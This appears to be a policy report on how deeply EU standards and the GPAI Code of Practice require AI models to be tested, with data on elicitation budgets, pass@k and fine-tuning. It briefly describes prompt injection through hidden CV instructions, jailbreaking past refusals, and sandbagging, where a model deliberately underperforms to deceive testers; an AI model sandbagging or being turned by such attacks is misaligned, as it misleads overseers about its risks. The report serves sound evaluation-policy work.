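A standard that does not set an acceptable success rate for attacks does not determine how many tests are enough, and the number can vary widely. Suppose two companies test whether hidden instructions in CVs can manipulate their ranking systems. The first accepts a success rate of up to 10% and the second accepts up to 1%. Both want 95% confidence that the true rate is below their limit. If the attempts are independent and all of them fail, the first company needs 29 attempts and the second needs 299.

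The draft does limit this freedom. The criteria must be objective, an annex discusses the evidence behind them, and the provider must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft also defines foreseeable misuse to include intentional misuse, so a provider could not ignore doctored CVs by arguing that honest applicants would never submit them. An authority could use these provisions to challenge a 10% limit, but it would have to dispute the provider's reasons, because the draft sets no minimum number.

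Clause 8 of the draft is devoted to testing, with sections on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The free sample includes the draft's headings, scope and definitions but not the text of this clause, so the clause could still contain a numerical requirement. However, a general minimum would fit poorly with a document that leaves the acceptable level of risk open. DIN, the German standards body, sells its edition of the draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

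Access to drafts is a separate problem, because the 2024 judgment on public access concerned harmonised standards that already form part of EU law, which drafts do not. Yet outside researchers could most easily persuade a committee to change a weak testing clause during drafting.

### Accuracy and robustness

In 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, EN 18229-2, according to DIN's project page *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 2 now covers transparency, according to an entry of the same name on StandICT.eu, a website that tracks digital standards. Accuracy has moved to part 4 and robustness to part 5. DIN dates the start of the accuracy project to 4 August 2026, and the robustness project began the same day.

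Neither new part has a public draft. The part 4 abstract on StandICT.eu lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and doesn't mention test methods or thresholds. An abstract this short is weak evidence about the final content.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers providers to EN 18229-2 for more information on testing accuracy, but EN 18229-2 now covers transparency, so the reference is wrong unless JTC 21 has corrected it. The draft also lists supporting standards on how to evaluate computer vision and language-processing systems. ISO/IEC 23282, on language processing, is probably the closest of these to general-purpose models, but the draft describes its purpose as evaluating accuracy, and an accurate model can still have a dangerous capability that no one has looked for.

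### The cybersecurity draft

The draft cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, comes closest to addressing testing depth. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the sample of the May 2026 version, lists a chapter on verification and testing with headings for adversarial testing, red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers) and acceptance criteria. Another heading is "Attacker knowledge assumptions", so the committee has at least considered how much testers should know about the system they attack.

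None of the chapter's headings mentions an attack budget, but the text under "Test design and execution", which the sample leaves out, could still include one. The whole chapter covers every type of attack in about three pages, so detailed test protocols seem unlikely, though a minimum number of attempts could be stated in one sentence.

The draft's introduction suggests that JTC 21 prefers flexibility. It says that techniques are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than for others. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. If JTC 21 wrote a minimum effort into the standard, a provider could cite this principle to argue for doing less.

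The draft is also mainly about protecting an AI system from malicious third parties, such as an applicant who manipulates a ranking, whereas people testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities often want to know whether a user could get its help to harm someone else. The two concerns overlap in what the draft calls direct prompt injection, where an attacker gives a system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use. A user who talks a chatbot out of refusing a dangerous request does much the same thing, so a good rule on the number and variety of such attempts could be useful beyond high-risk systems.

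A developer could voluntarily apply the draft to a general-purpose model, since the draft's introduction allows use outside the high-risk category. But JTC 21 wrote it to support Article 15(5), so following it would not create a presumption of conformity with the evaluation duty in Article 55.

### International standards and ETSI's report

Under the Commission's request, JTC 21 may build on texts from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC only if those texts are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach. The Joint Research Centre points out that many existing texts aim to protect the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects people from harm.

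ISO and IEC also have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with a part on red teaming. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 does not include the series in its overview of standards that support the AI Act. A clause on testing effort in an ISO/IEC document would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

ETSI's 2024 report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* describes specific attack methods, including some that require no knowledge of a system's internals. It also addresses when testing is sufficient, in a chapter on "test adequacy criteria". These include coverage criteria based on activations, the values that a neural network's units take when it processes an input. Such criteria typically measure how much of the network's internal behaviour a set of tests has triggered.

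Coverage is attractive to standards writers because it does not depend on counting attempts, so a hundred copies of one prompt would add almost nothing to it. But high coverage does not show that the tests included the particular wording that makes a language model reveal a dangerous skill, nor does it show what the model could do with better tools or after fine-tuning. A committee could use coverage to detect repetitive testing, but it would be a poor substitute for a required level of effort.

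Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, and the request specifically mentions testing and validation procedures for high-risk systems. The report could therefore feed into a harmonised standard, though as a technical report it cannot itself support a presumption of conformity.

### No request for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) described the requirements in terms of high-risk systems, before lawmakers had agreed on the chapter about general-purpose models. The 2025 request came after that chapter had become law but kept the same scope, covering only Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. The JTC 21 standards described in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) respond to the 2025 request.

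The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) did not fill this gap. It added a sentence to Article 40(2) about complying with the AI Act and older product laws together, which may help a manufacturer of machinery with an AI component but does not require a standard on evaluating general-purpose models. No harmonised standard on elicitation for the most capable models is therefore in preparation.

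Some testing of these models will happen indirectly. The Joint Research Centre expects the standards to apply to high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model. A company that builds its CV-ranking system on another developer's language model would then have to test the combined product. Under the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, it would have to decide what checks are needed to ensure that supplied components meet the requirements, and it could ask the model's developer for test records. But it would be looking for problems that affect job applicants, so it would have little reason to check whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

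The Commission's 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, and JTC 21 began its separate accuracy and robustness projects less than seven months before that date. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request so that the committee can finish them, and it could then widen the scope to include the evaluation duty in Article 55. To get a standard that sets how deeply models must be tested, the Commission would have to explicitly request a minimum testing effort, because JTC 21 could satisfy wording like the current request's by requiring each developer to write its own test plan.

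## What the Code of Practice requires on elicitation, and what developers report

The Code of Practice has a rule on how thoroughly developers should test general-purpose models, which no European standard has. Independent experts appointed by the Commission finished the Code in July 2025. Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers the testing of models with systemic risk. The appendix applies to companies that sign the chapter, and following it creates no presumption of conformity. It requires thorough elicitation but describes it in general terms, with few figures. The drafters removed a target for testing effort that had appeared in an earlier draft.

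### What Appendix 3 requires

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). The appendix gives as examples adapting run-time computing, rate limits (caps on how many requests a tester can send), scaffolding and tools, and using fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Because these are only examples, a signatory could probably leave out fine-tuning if the rest of its testing was state of the art.

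Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model the way people will use it, for example by giving it equivalent tools. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent therefore cannot test the model only in a chat window.

The choice of scenario affects how much work testers must do. Suppose a developer studies the risk that its model helps criminals break into hospital networks. Testers can match a lone amateur with a chatbot subscription in an afternoon of prompting, but they may need weeks to build the scaffolding that a gang with its own programmers would use. Developers write their own scenarios, and the Code requires only that these be "appropriate", including in number and detail. The state-of-the-art duty should stop a developer from choosing the amateur to save effort, since it applies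 whoever the attacker is.

The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. A developer therefore cannot defend a shallow test by showing that its competitors test the same way. But the definition does not specify what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation, so two capable teams could disagree about whether it means fine-tuning on a hundred examples or a hundred thousand.

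The Code also accepts a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This makes sense for a weak model, but it is close to circular for elicitation, because a model may score low only because the method is weak.

Appendix 3.3 covers tests of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Testers must check whether these safeguards hold up under attacks such as fine-tuning or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it). The more the decision to accept a risk relies on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. If a developer knows that its model could help someone make a pathogen, and releases it only because a filter blocks such requests, it must test the filter very thoroughly. If the model lacks the knowledge, a lighter test is enough. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the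 appendix does not specify how much time or other resources testers should get to attack the filter.

Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures where appropriate. A model that refuses a dangerous request can get the same score as one that cannot answer it, and testers can tell the two apart by using a version that does not refuse. Testers must also have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods.

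Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. A signatory can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

All these rules apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before putting a model on the market. During development, the signatory can also run lighter tests that do not have to meet the rules.

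### Numbers and open terms

The Code leaves most decisions about testing effort to the developer:

| Part of testing | Figure in the Code | Open wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | None | "Large enough sample sizes", as one sign of valid results |
| Computing | None | "Adequate compute budgets" |
| Fine-tuning | None | One of several example techniques |
| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example | Appropriate to the risk and the method |
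| Staff | Three years' relevant work experience, as one of three indicative qualifications | "Adequate staffing" |
| Search for outside evaluators | A public call open for 20 business days, as an example | "Early search efforts" |
| Evidence for the AI Office | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A description of how testers elicited the model |

Only the five samples are a fixed minimum. The 20 business days are an example, and it is hard to judge effort from them without knowing the number of testers. Two testers would have 40 working days between them, and ten would have 200.

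The samples let the AI Office look for signs of a badly run test, such as a tool that kept crashing. If a fault spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for more than the minimum number of samples, which could make this check more useful.

### How the drafters added and removed a target

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) proposed that, for the most severe risks, signatories would roughly match the elicitation effort in their leading research projects outside safety. Two performance indicators set targets in engineering hours. Elicitation for the highest-risk evaluations should take 75% as many hours as the company's largest non-safety project, and elicitation for lower risks should take 33%.

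The idea was attractive because a company's commercial work shows what it can get out of a model when it tries. A company that wants its model to top a coding benchmark, for example, may have good engineers work on it for months. The target would also have risen with the company's ambitions, without anyone having to revise the Code.

But the indicator was hard to apply because the text did not make clear whether to count all the hours spent on the largest project or only those spent on elicitation. If the project took 40,000 engineering hours, the target for the highest risks would be 30,000. If elicitation took 2,000 of those hours and only they counted, the target would be 1,500. A company might also have lowered its target by splitting its largest project in two.

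The drafters had called the indicators preliminary, and in March 2025 they removed all of them. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues said not to expect any in the final version either, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. In a note on elicitation, they explained that counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many providers and "would not be sufficient either". They dropped many of the other indicators because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. For example, the second draft set a target that 80% of a developer's highest-risk evaluations be state of the art, but a developer could have raised its percentage by dropping older tests instead of adding better ones.

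Both objections are sound, but they do not rule out every numerical requirement. A minimum number of attempts does not depend on how a company organises its engineers, and it would be harder to game if the rule also required varied prompts. The drafters' note on elicitation does not discuss a minimum number of attempts or a token budget, so the removal of the indicators is evidence against counting engineering hours but only weak evidence against other measures of effort.

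The drafters also generally preferred flexibility. The third draft's principles warn against unnecessary proxy metrics. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with room to adapt as technology changes. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. That guidance could include figures for testing effort, which the AI Office could probably change more easily than the Code.

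The definition of "state of the art" also changed. In the second draft, elicitation met this standard if it matched the best-known combination of techniques for that model or a comparable one, including techniques the developer used only internally. An inspector could have checked this by asking the company's product engineers how they get the best results from the model. The third draft replaced this with a definition that took into account industry consensus and AI Office guidance. The final definition requires more than industry consensus but no longer mentions a developer's own best techniques.

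The final text is stricter than the third draft because it clearly requires testers to at least match the abilities of potential misusers. The third draft required testers to match misusers' "realistic" abilities, and noted that some misusers might not be able to elicit a model fully. It also required testers to look for the upper limit of the model's capabilities, so a developer could have argued about which requirement took priority.

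The drafters became more lenient about repeat testing. Under the second draft, developers would have aimed to re-run all evaluations for the highest risk tier every six months. The third draft replaced this fixed cycle with flexible triggers, to avoid unnecessary work.

The final Code requires signatories to include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The more a developer tests, the narrower the margin it might leave. The third draft called for the margin to be expressed as a percentage or in similar terms where possible, but the final text requires only that it be appropriate. To judge whether a margin is wide enough, an authority would need some idea of how much more a determined user could get from the model than the tests did, and deeper testing is the most direct way to find out.

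### Why the Code describes a thief's budget but not a misuser's

The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model. Signatories must say which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define such attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

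The Code has no such profile for people who might misuse a model, even though Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match their abilities. The drafters could have written one in a sentence, such as "five programmers with three months and €200,000 of computing". An inspector could then have asked whether the testers had similar resources.

The drafters do not explain the difference in their note on elicitation, but the earlier drafts suggest a reason. For security, the drafters could use an existing scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The second and third drafts required RAND's SL3 security level, which is designed to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The final attacker profile probably comes from that scale. The drafts cite no comparable scale for elicitation.

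Misusers also vary more than thieves do. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs laboratory skills as well as a model, and a government that wants to manipulate an election may have a large staff. If the risk is that humans lose control of the model, there may be no misuser. A single profile is therefore impractical, but a separate one for each risk is still possible. The Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation usually involve a human misuser, and the fourth risk is loss of control.

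Testers who follow the Code's example could have far fewer resources than the thief described in its glossary. Ten professionals working for four months put in about 800 working days, while five testers with 20 business days put in 100. The comparison is rough because stealing a model and testing it are different jobs. But a thief who obtained the weights could then fine-tune the model, and testers would need considerable resources to find out what fine-tuning would achieve.

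### What industry objected to

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Microsoft asked the drafters to remove "overly prescriptive internal assessment requirements". Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

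Microsoft objected to the list of qualifications for testers, such as a PhD, and wanted outside testing to be optional. It argued that the science of evaluation is young, that few outside experts can assess these models and that there are no agreed criteria for a good assessor. These are fair points, and a rigid list could exclude capable testers. But the shortage of assessors is a better reason for an exception than for making outside testing voluntary. The final Code calls the qualifications "indicative" and keeps outside testing, with an exception for developers that cannot find outside testers.

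Microsoft also asked for the Code to cover only the model, not the systems that companies build around it. This would have made testing shallower, because scaffolding and tools belong to those systems and a test of the model alone could miss what it can do with them. The drafters kept the duty to match testing to the expected use.

Microsoft did not single out the elicitation rule for criticism. It sent its paper four weeks after the drafters had published the third draft, which already lacked the performance indicators, so the paper cannot have caused their removal. Companies may have objected earlier, since the second draft drew 336 survey responses. In their note on elicitation, the drafters do not attribute the change to any particular group.

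Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient" and said its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The drafters had strengthened the reporting duties when they dropped the indicators. If they had heavily cut those duties as well, the AI Office would have had neither a target for testing effort nor a good record of what developers did.

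Industry groups liked the final version better. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) saw "additional flexibility" in it. The German digital association Bitkom welcomed that the safety rules focus on results and prescribe no methods, which it thought suited a fast-moving field.

Focusing on results works well when an inspector can check them. For elicitation, the desired result is an accurate estimate of the most a model can do, which an inspector cannot check without testing the model further. A rule on elicitation must therefore address methods or effort, unless the inspector repeats the work. The same disagreement would probably arise in JTC 21 over any figure.

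According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it could harm AI innovation in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### What developers disclose

A committee setting a minimum would probably start with what developers already do. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about the elicitation methods in Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported some of their methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

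Anthropic reported the widest range of techniques, which it used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests on biological and other weapons, its testers used tools, a version of the model without refusals, and prompts that they revised after studying failures. In one virology test, they reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. For cyberattack tests, Anthropic reported flexible token limits and scaffolding that automatically summarised long sessions.

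OpenAI reported pass@12 for cybersecurity tests of GPT-5. It also said that it used scaffolding, prompting and special training, including training versions that do not refuse requests, "where relevant". The Future of Life Institute points out that OpenAI did not specify in its system card, the report published with the model, which technique it used in which test. Readers therefore cannot tell from a low score whether OpenAI had tried special training for that test.

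Google DeepMind reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 retries in tests of whether it would deceive people.

These figures would have very different effects as legal minimums. The table applies them to a model that succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts. The last column shows what a tester could conclude if every attempt failed.

| Reported test | Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one success | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence if all attempts fail |
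|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, virology | 5 | 10% | Above 45% |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity, lowest figure | 10 | 18% | Above 26% |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 12 | 22% | Above 22% |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity, highest figure | 50 | 64% | Above 6% |

The table does not rank the companies, because they tested different skills in different ways. Five long attempts with good tools may reveal more than fifty short ones. But a committee that adopted "current practice" as its minimum would still have to choose a number from a wide range. A minimum of five attempts would require no change from any of these three developers, while a minimum of fifty would require several times as many attempts in tests like Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

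Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research show a similar problem with time. The company reported 43 runs of 45 minutes in one setup and 16 runs of two hours in another, for a total of about 32 hours in each setup. Shorter runs give the model more fresh starts but less time to recover from mistakes. A standard that required 32 hours in total would let the developer choose the run length, which could change the score.

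Fine-tuning is even harder to compare. The institute's summary mentions OpenAI's special training and Anthropic's model without refusals, but not how many training examples or how much computing either company used. A committee would therefore have little public evidence for choosing a minimum.

All eight models date from 2025, and developers may test their newer models differently. Some of the disclosures also predate the Code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was already on the market when the Code appeared, so its report is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind responds to Appendix 3.

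A developer may have tested its model thoroughly but published nothing, or published a long list of techniques that it applied badly. Meta did not sign the Code, so its silence does not break any commitment under it. Signatories send the AI Office a full report, including how they elicited the model and what resources the testers had, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

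The assessors who scored developers' safety frameworks in December 2025 found the same lack of detail. Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so even a perfect score would not show how it had tested a particular model.

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, could make public reports easier to compare. It lists what a developer should disclose about each test, including how testers elicited the model's capabilities. A report on a shallow test could still meet the standard, but readers could see that the test was shallow.

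The AI Office is best placed to find out what developers do, because signatories send it their full reports. It must protect confidential information, but it could perhaps publish ranges for attempts, computing and fine-tuning without naming companies. Without such figures, a standards committee would have to base its minimum on what a few developers choose to publish.

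## Experiments on how test results change with effort

Besides what developers disclose about their testing, a standards committee can use experiments in which researchers vary the effort and measure how a model's score changes. The researchers found no single level of effort after which scores stop rising. In cyberattack tests, most models were still improving at the largest budgets the researchers tried, while on medical questions a larger computing budget made almost no difference.

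### Computing in cyberattack tests

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes experiments it ran with the security company Irregular. According to the report, larger token budgets used to make little difference because models lost track of long tasks and struggled to recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

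Each time AISI doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is between four and five doublings, so each would add about five points. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, examines where such curves level off. In it, ten models attempted 71 short hacking tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. None of their scores had levelled off. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so even a slow rise qualified.

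Another experiment used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated environment that a model must attack in 32 steps. Five models had up to 100 million tokens each, and three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. A plateau can therefore mean either that a model is weak or that it has little of the test left to complete.

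AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for this range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A standard that allowed testers to stop at 10 million tokens would have let every developer report that its model could not complete the attack.

AISI also measures capability as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens a task needs is roughly proportional to the time a person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

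AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress. Without it, the newest models succeed so often on AISI's short tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon from them. The limit is useful for comparing models but would be a poor choice for a legal test of a model's maximum capability.

Larger budgets are affordable, at least for short tasks. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs of each of the 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A committee would struggle to justify a much lower limit on cost grounds, although long tasks and many repeats would make a full evaluation more expensive.

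### Where extra computing helps less

The same AISI researchers tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at the budget testers typically use with scores at a much larger one. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
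|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Gains were small on both TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the researchers raised the typical budget by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, they nearly doubled the budget, and most models gained almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

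AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded. It helps less where feedback is weak or absent, as with medical questions. This explanation fits the results, but AISI treats the reason as an open question. If the explanation is right, a committee would need to set different budgets for different risks, because fifty million tokens might be too few for a long cyberattack but a waste of money for a set of biology questions.

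Other experiments also found that the benefit of larger budgets depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, an offensive security benchmark, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system improved across the whole range, though the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank.

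### What pass@k measures

Developers often report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Testers do not know *p*, so they make *n* attempts, count the successes *c* and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. The estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which warns that putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives results that are consistently too low. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@10 of 20%, and the simpler formula gives 18%.

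The estimator works only if *n* is at least as large as *k*, so a tester who has made five attempts cannot use it to calculate the chance of success in fifty.

Pass@k also assumes that every attempt starts fresh and has the same chance of success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, so pass@k may understate what an attacker can achieve by learning from each failure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a simpler mistake, in which testers run many checks on a single answer and count each check as an attempt.

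Averages over many tasks can also be misleading. As a model makes more attempts, its failure rate on each task falls exponentially, but its average success across tasks rises slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few very hard tasks, on which the model almost never succeeds, cause this slow rise.

For example, suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks in a test and 0.1% of the time on the other half. Its average pass rate is 50% after 20 attempts and 55% after 100. A tester could easily conclude that the curve has almost levelled off. After 1,000 attempts, however, the average reaches 82%, because the model has begun to solve the hard tasks, which may well be the ones a regulator cares about most.

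Testers may not need to make all those attempts. Kazdan and colleagues used up to about a hundred attempts per task to predict success after as many as a thousand. They modelled how difficulty varies between tasks and made more of their attempts on the hardest ones. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. A committee could accept such a forecast in place of a thousand real attempts, but it would still assume that attackers do not learn from failure.

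### One long attempt or many short ones

Requiring a minimum number of attempts does not fix the total effort, because a developer can shorten each attempt. AISI's researchers compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. At the largest budgets, using ten runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

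Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored lower on FrontierMath when the budget was split into ten short runs than when it went to one long run. A standard that required ten attempts without fixing the total budget could therefore make a strong model look weaker, so it would also have to set a minimum budget for each attempt.

*When Agents Slow Down* also compares continuing one session with starting new ones. Beyond a certain budget, starting new sessions brought larger gains, but that budget varied with the system and the task. A single rule on how to divide the budget would suit some tests and weaken others.

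Repeated submissions within one run improved results on all five benchmarks. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam required 12 or 13. On that exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the researchers told models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not.

On HealthBench, the scoring rule affected how much extra effort helped. Giving models more tokens hardly raised their scores, but letting them submit repeatedly added 14 points because the researchers counted the best answer in each run. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An expert user could pick out the good answer more easily than a novice.

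### The same model with different scaffolds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a trained model cheaply, including prompting, tools and scaffolding. They estimated that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. More recent comparisons have found smaller differences, but they mostly compare one capable scaffold with another.

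METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has tested whether models perform better in their developers' own products (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best-rated one, and in OpenAI's Codex.

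Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the alternative it was tested against. When METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed.

This is good evidence that a developer need not use a polished commercial scaffold to test a model on software tasks, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Companies designed Claude Code and Codex mainly for use with a person who checks in regularly, whereas METR's tests run without one. METR also thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage the model from giving up early, could moderately improve the products' results.

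*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared coding scaffolds on two models. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. Most of those differences in success rate could have been due to chance.

A tight budget can turn that difference in cost into a difference in measured capability. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares Codex with a scaffold called Terminus-2 on a version of TerminalBench. With the standard time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex. When the researchers extended the limit by up to 32 times, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. The choice of scaffold could decide the result under a strict time limit, so a committee has less need to prescribe one if it sets a generous budget,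 at least for coding.

Results from cyber tests are less clear. In its March 2026 experiments, AISI could not precisely separate the effects of scaffold design from those of the model. It acknowledges that its simple scaffold and token limit lead it to understate what models can do. A developer using a similar scaffold would have to allow for its model being more capable than its tests indicate, but these experiments do not show by how much.

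### How much fine-tuning reveals

In August 2025, before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods and gave the model tools.

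The effect differed between the two fields. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version answered and scored above the human expert baseline. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. The original model had not refused these tasks and had already been trained extensively to use tools, so the researchers had less hidden capability to bring out.

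OpenAI compared the results with those of its o3 model, which it had placed below "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology benchmark and scored lower on the others, and it did not beat o3 on any cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this fine-tuning.

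The study is a useful example of an attack budget stated in advance, but its result is a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple and further training on relevant documents might have raised the result. They did not fine-tune the other companies' open models they used for comparison, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities.

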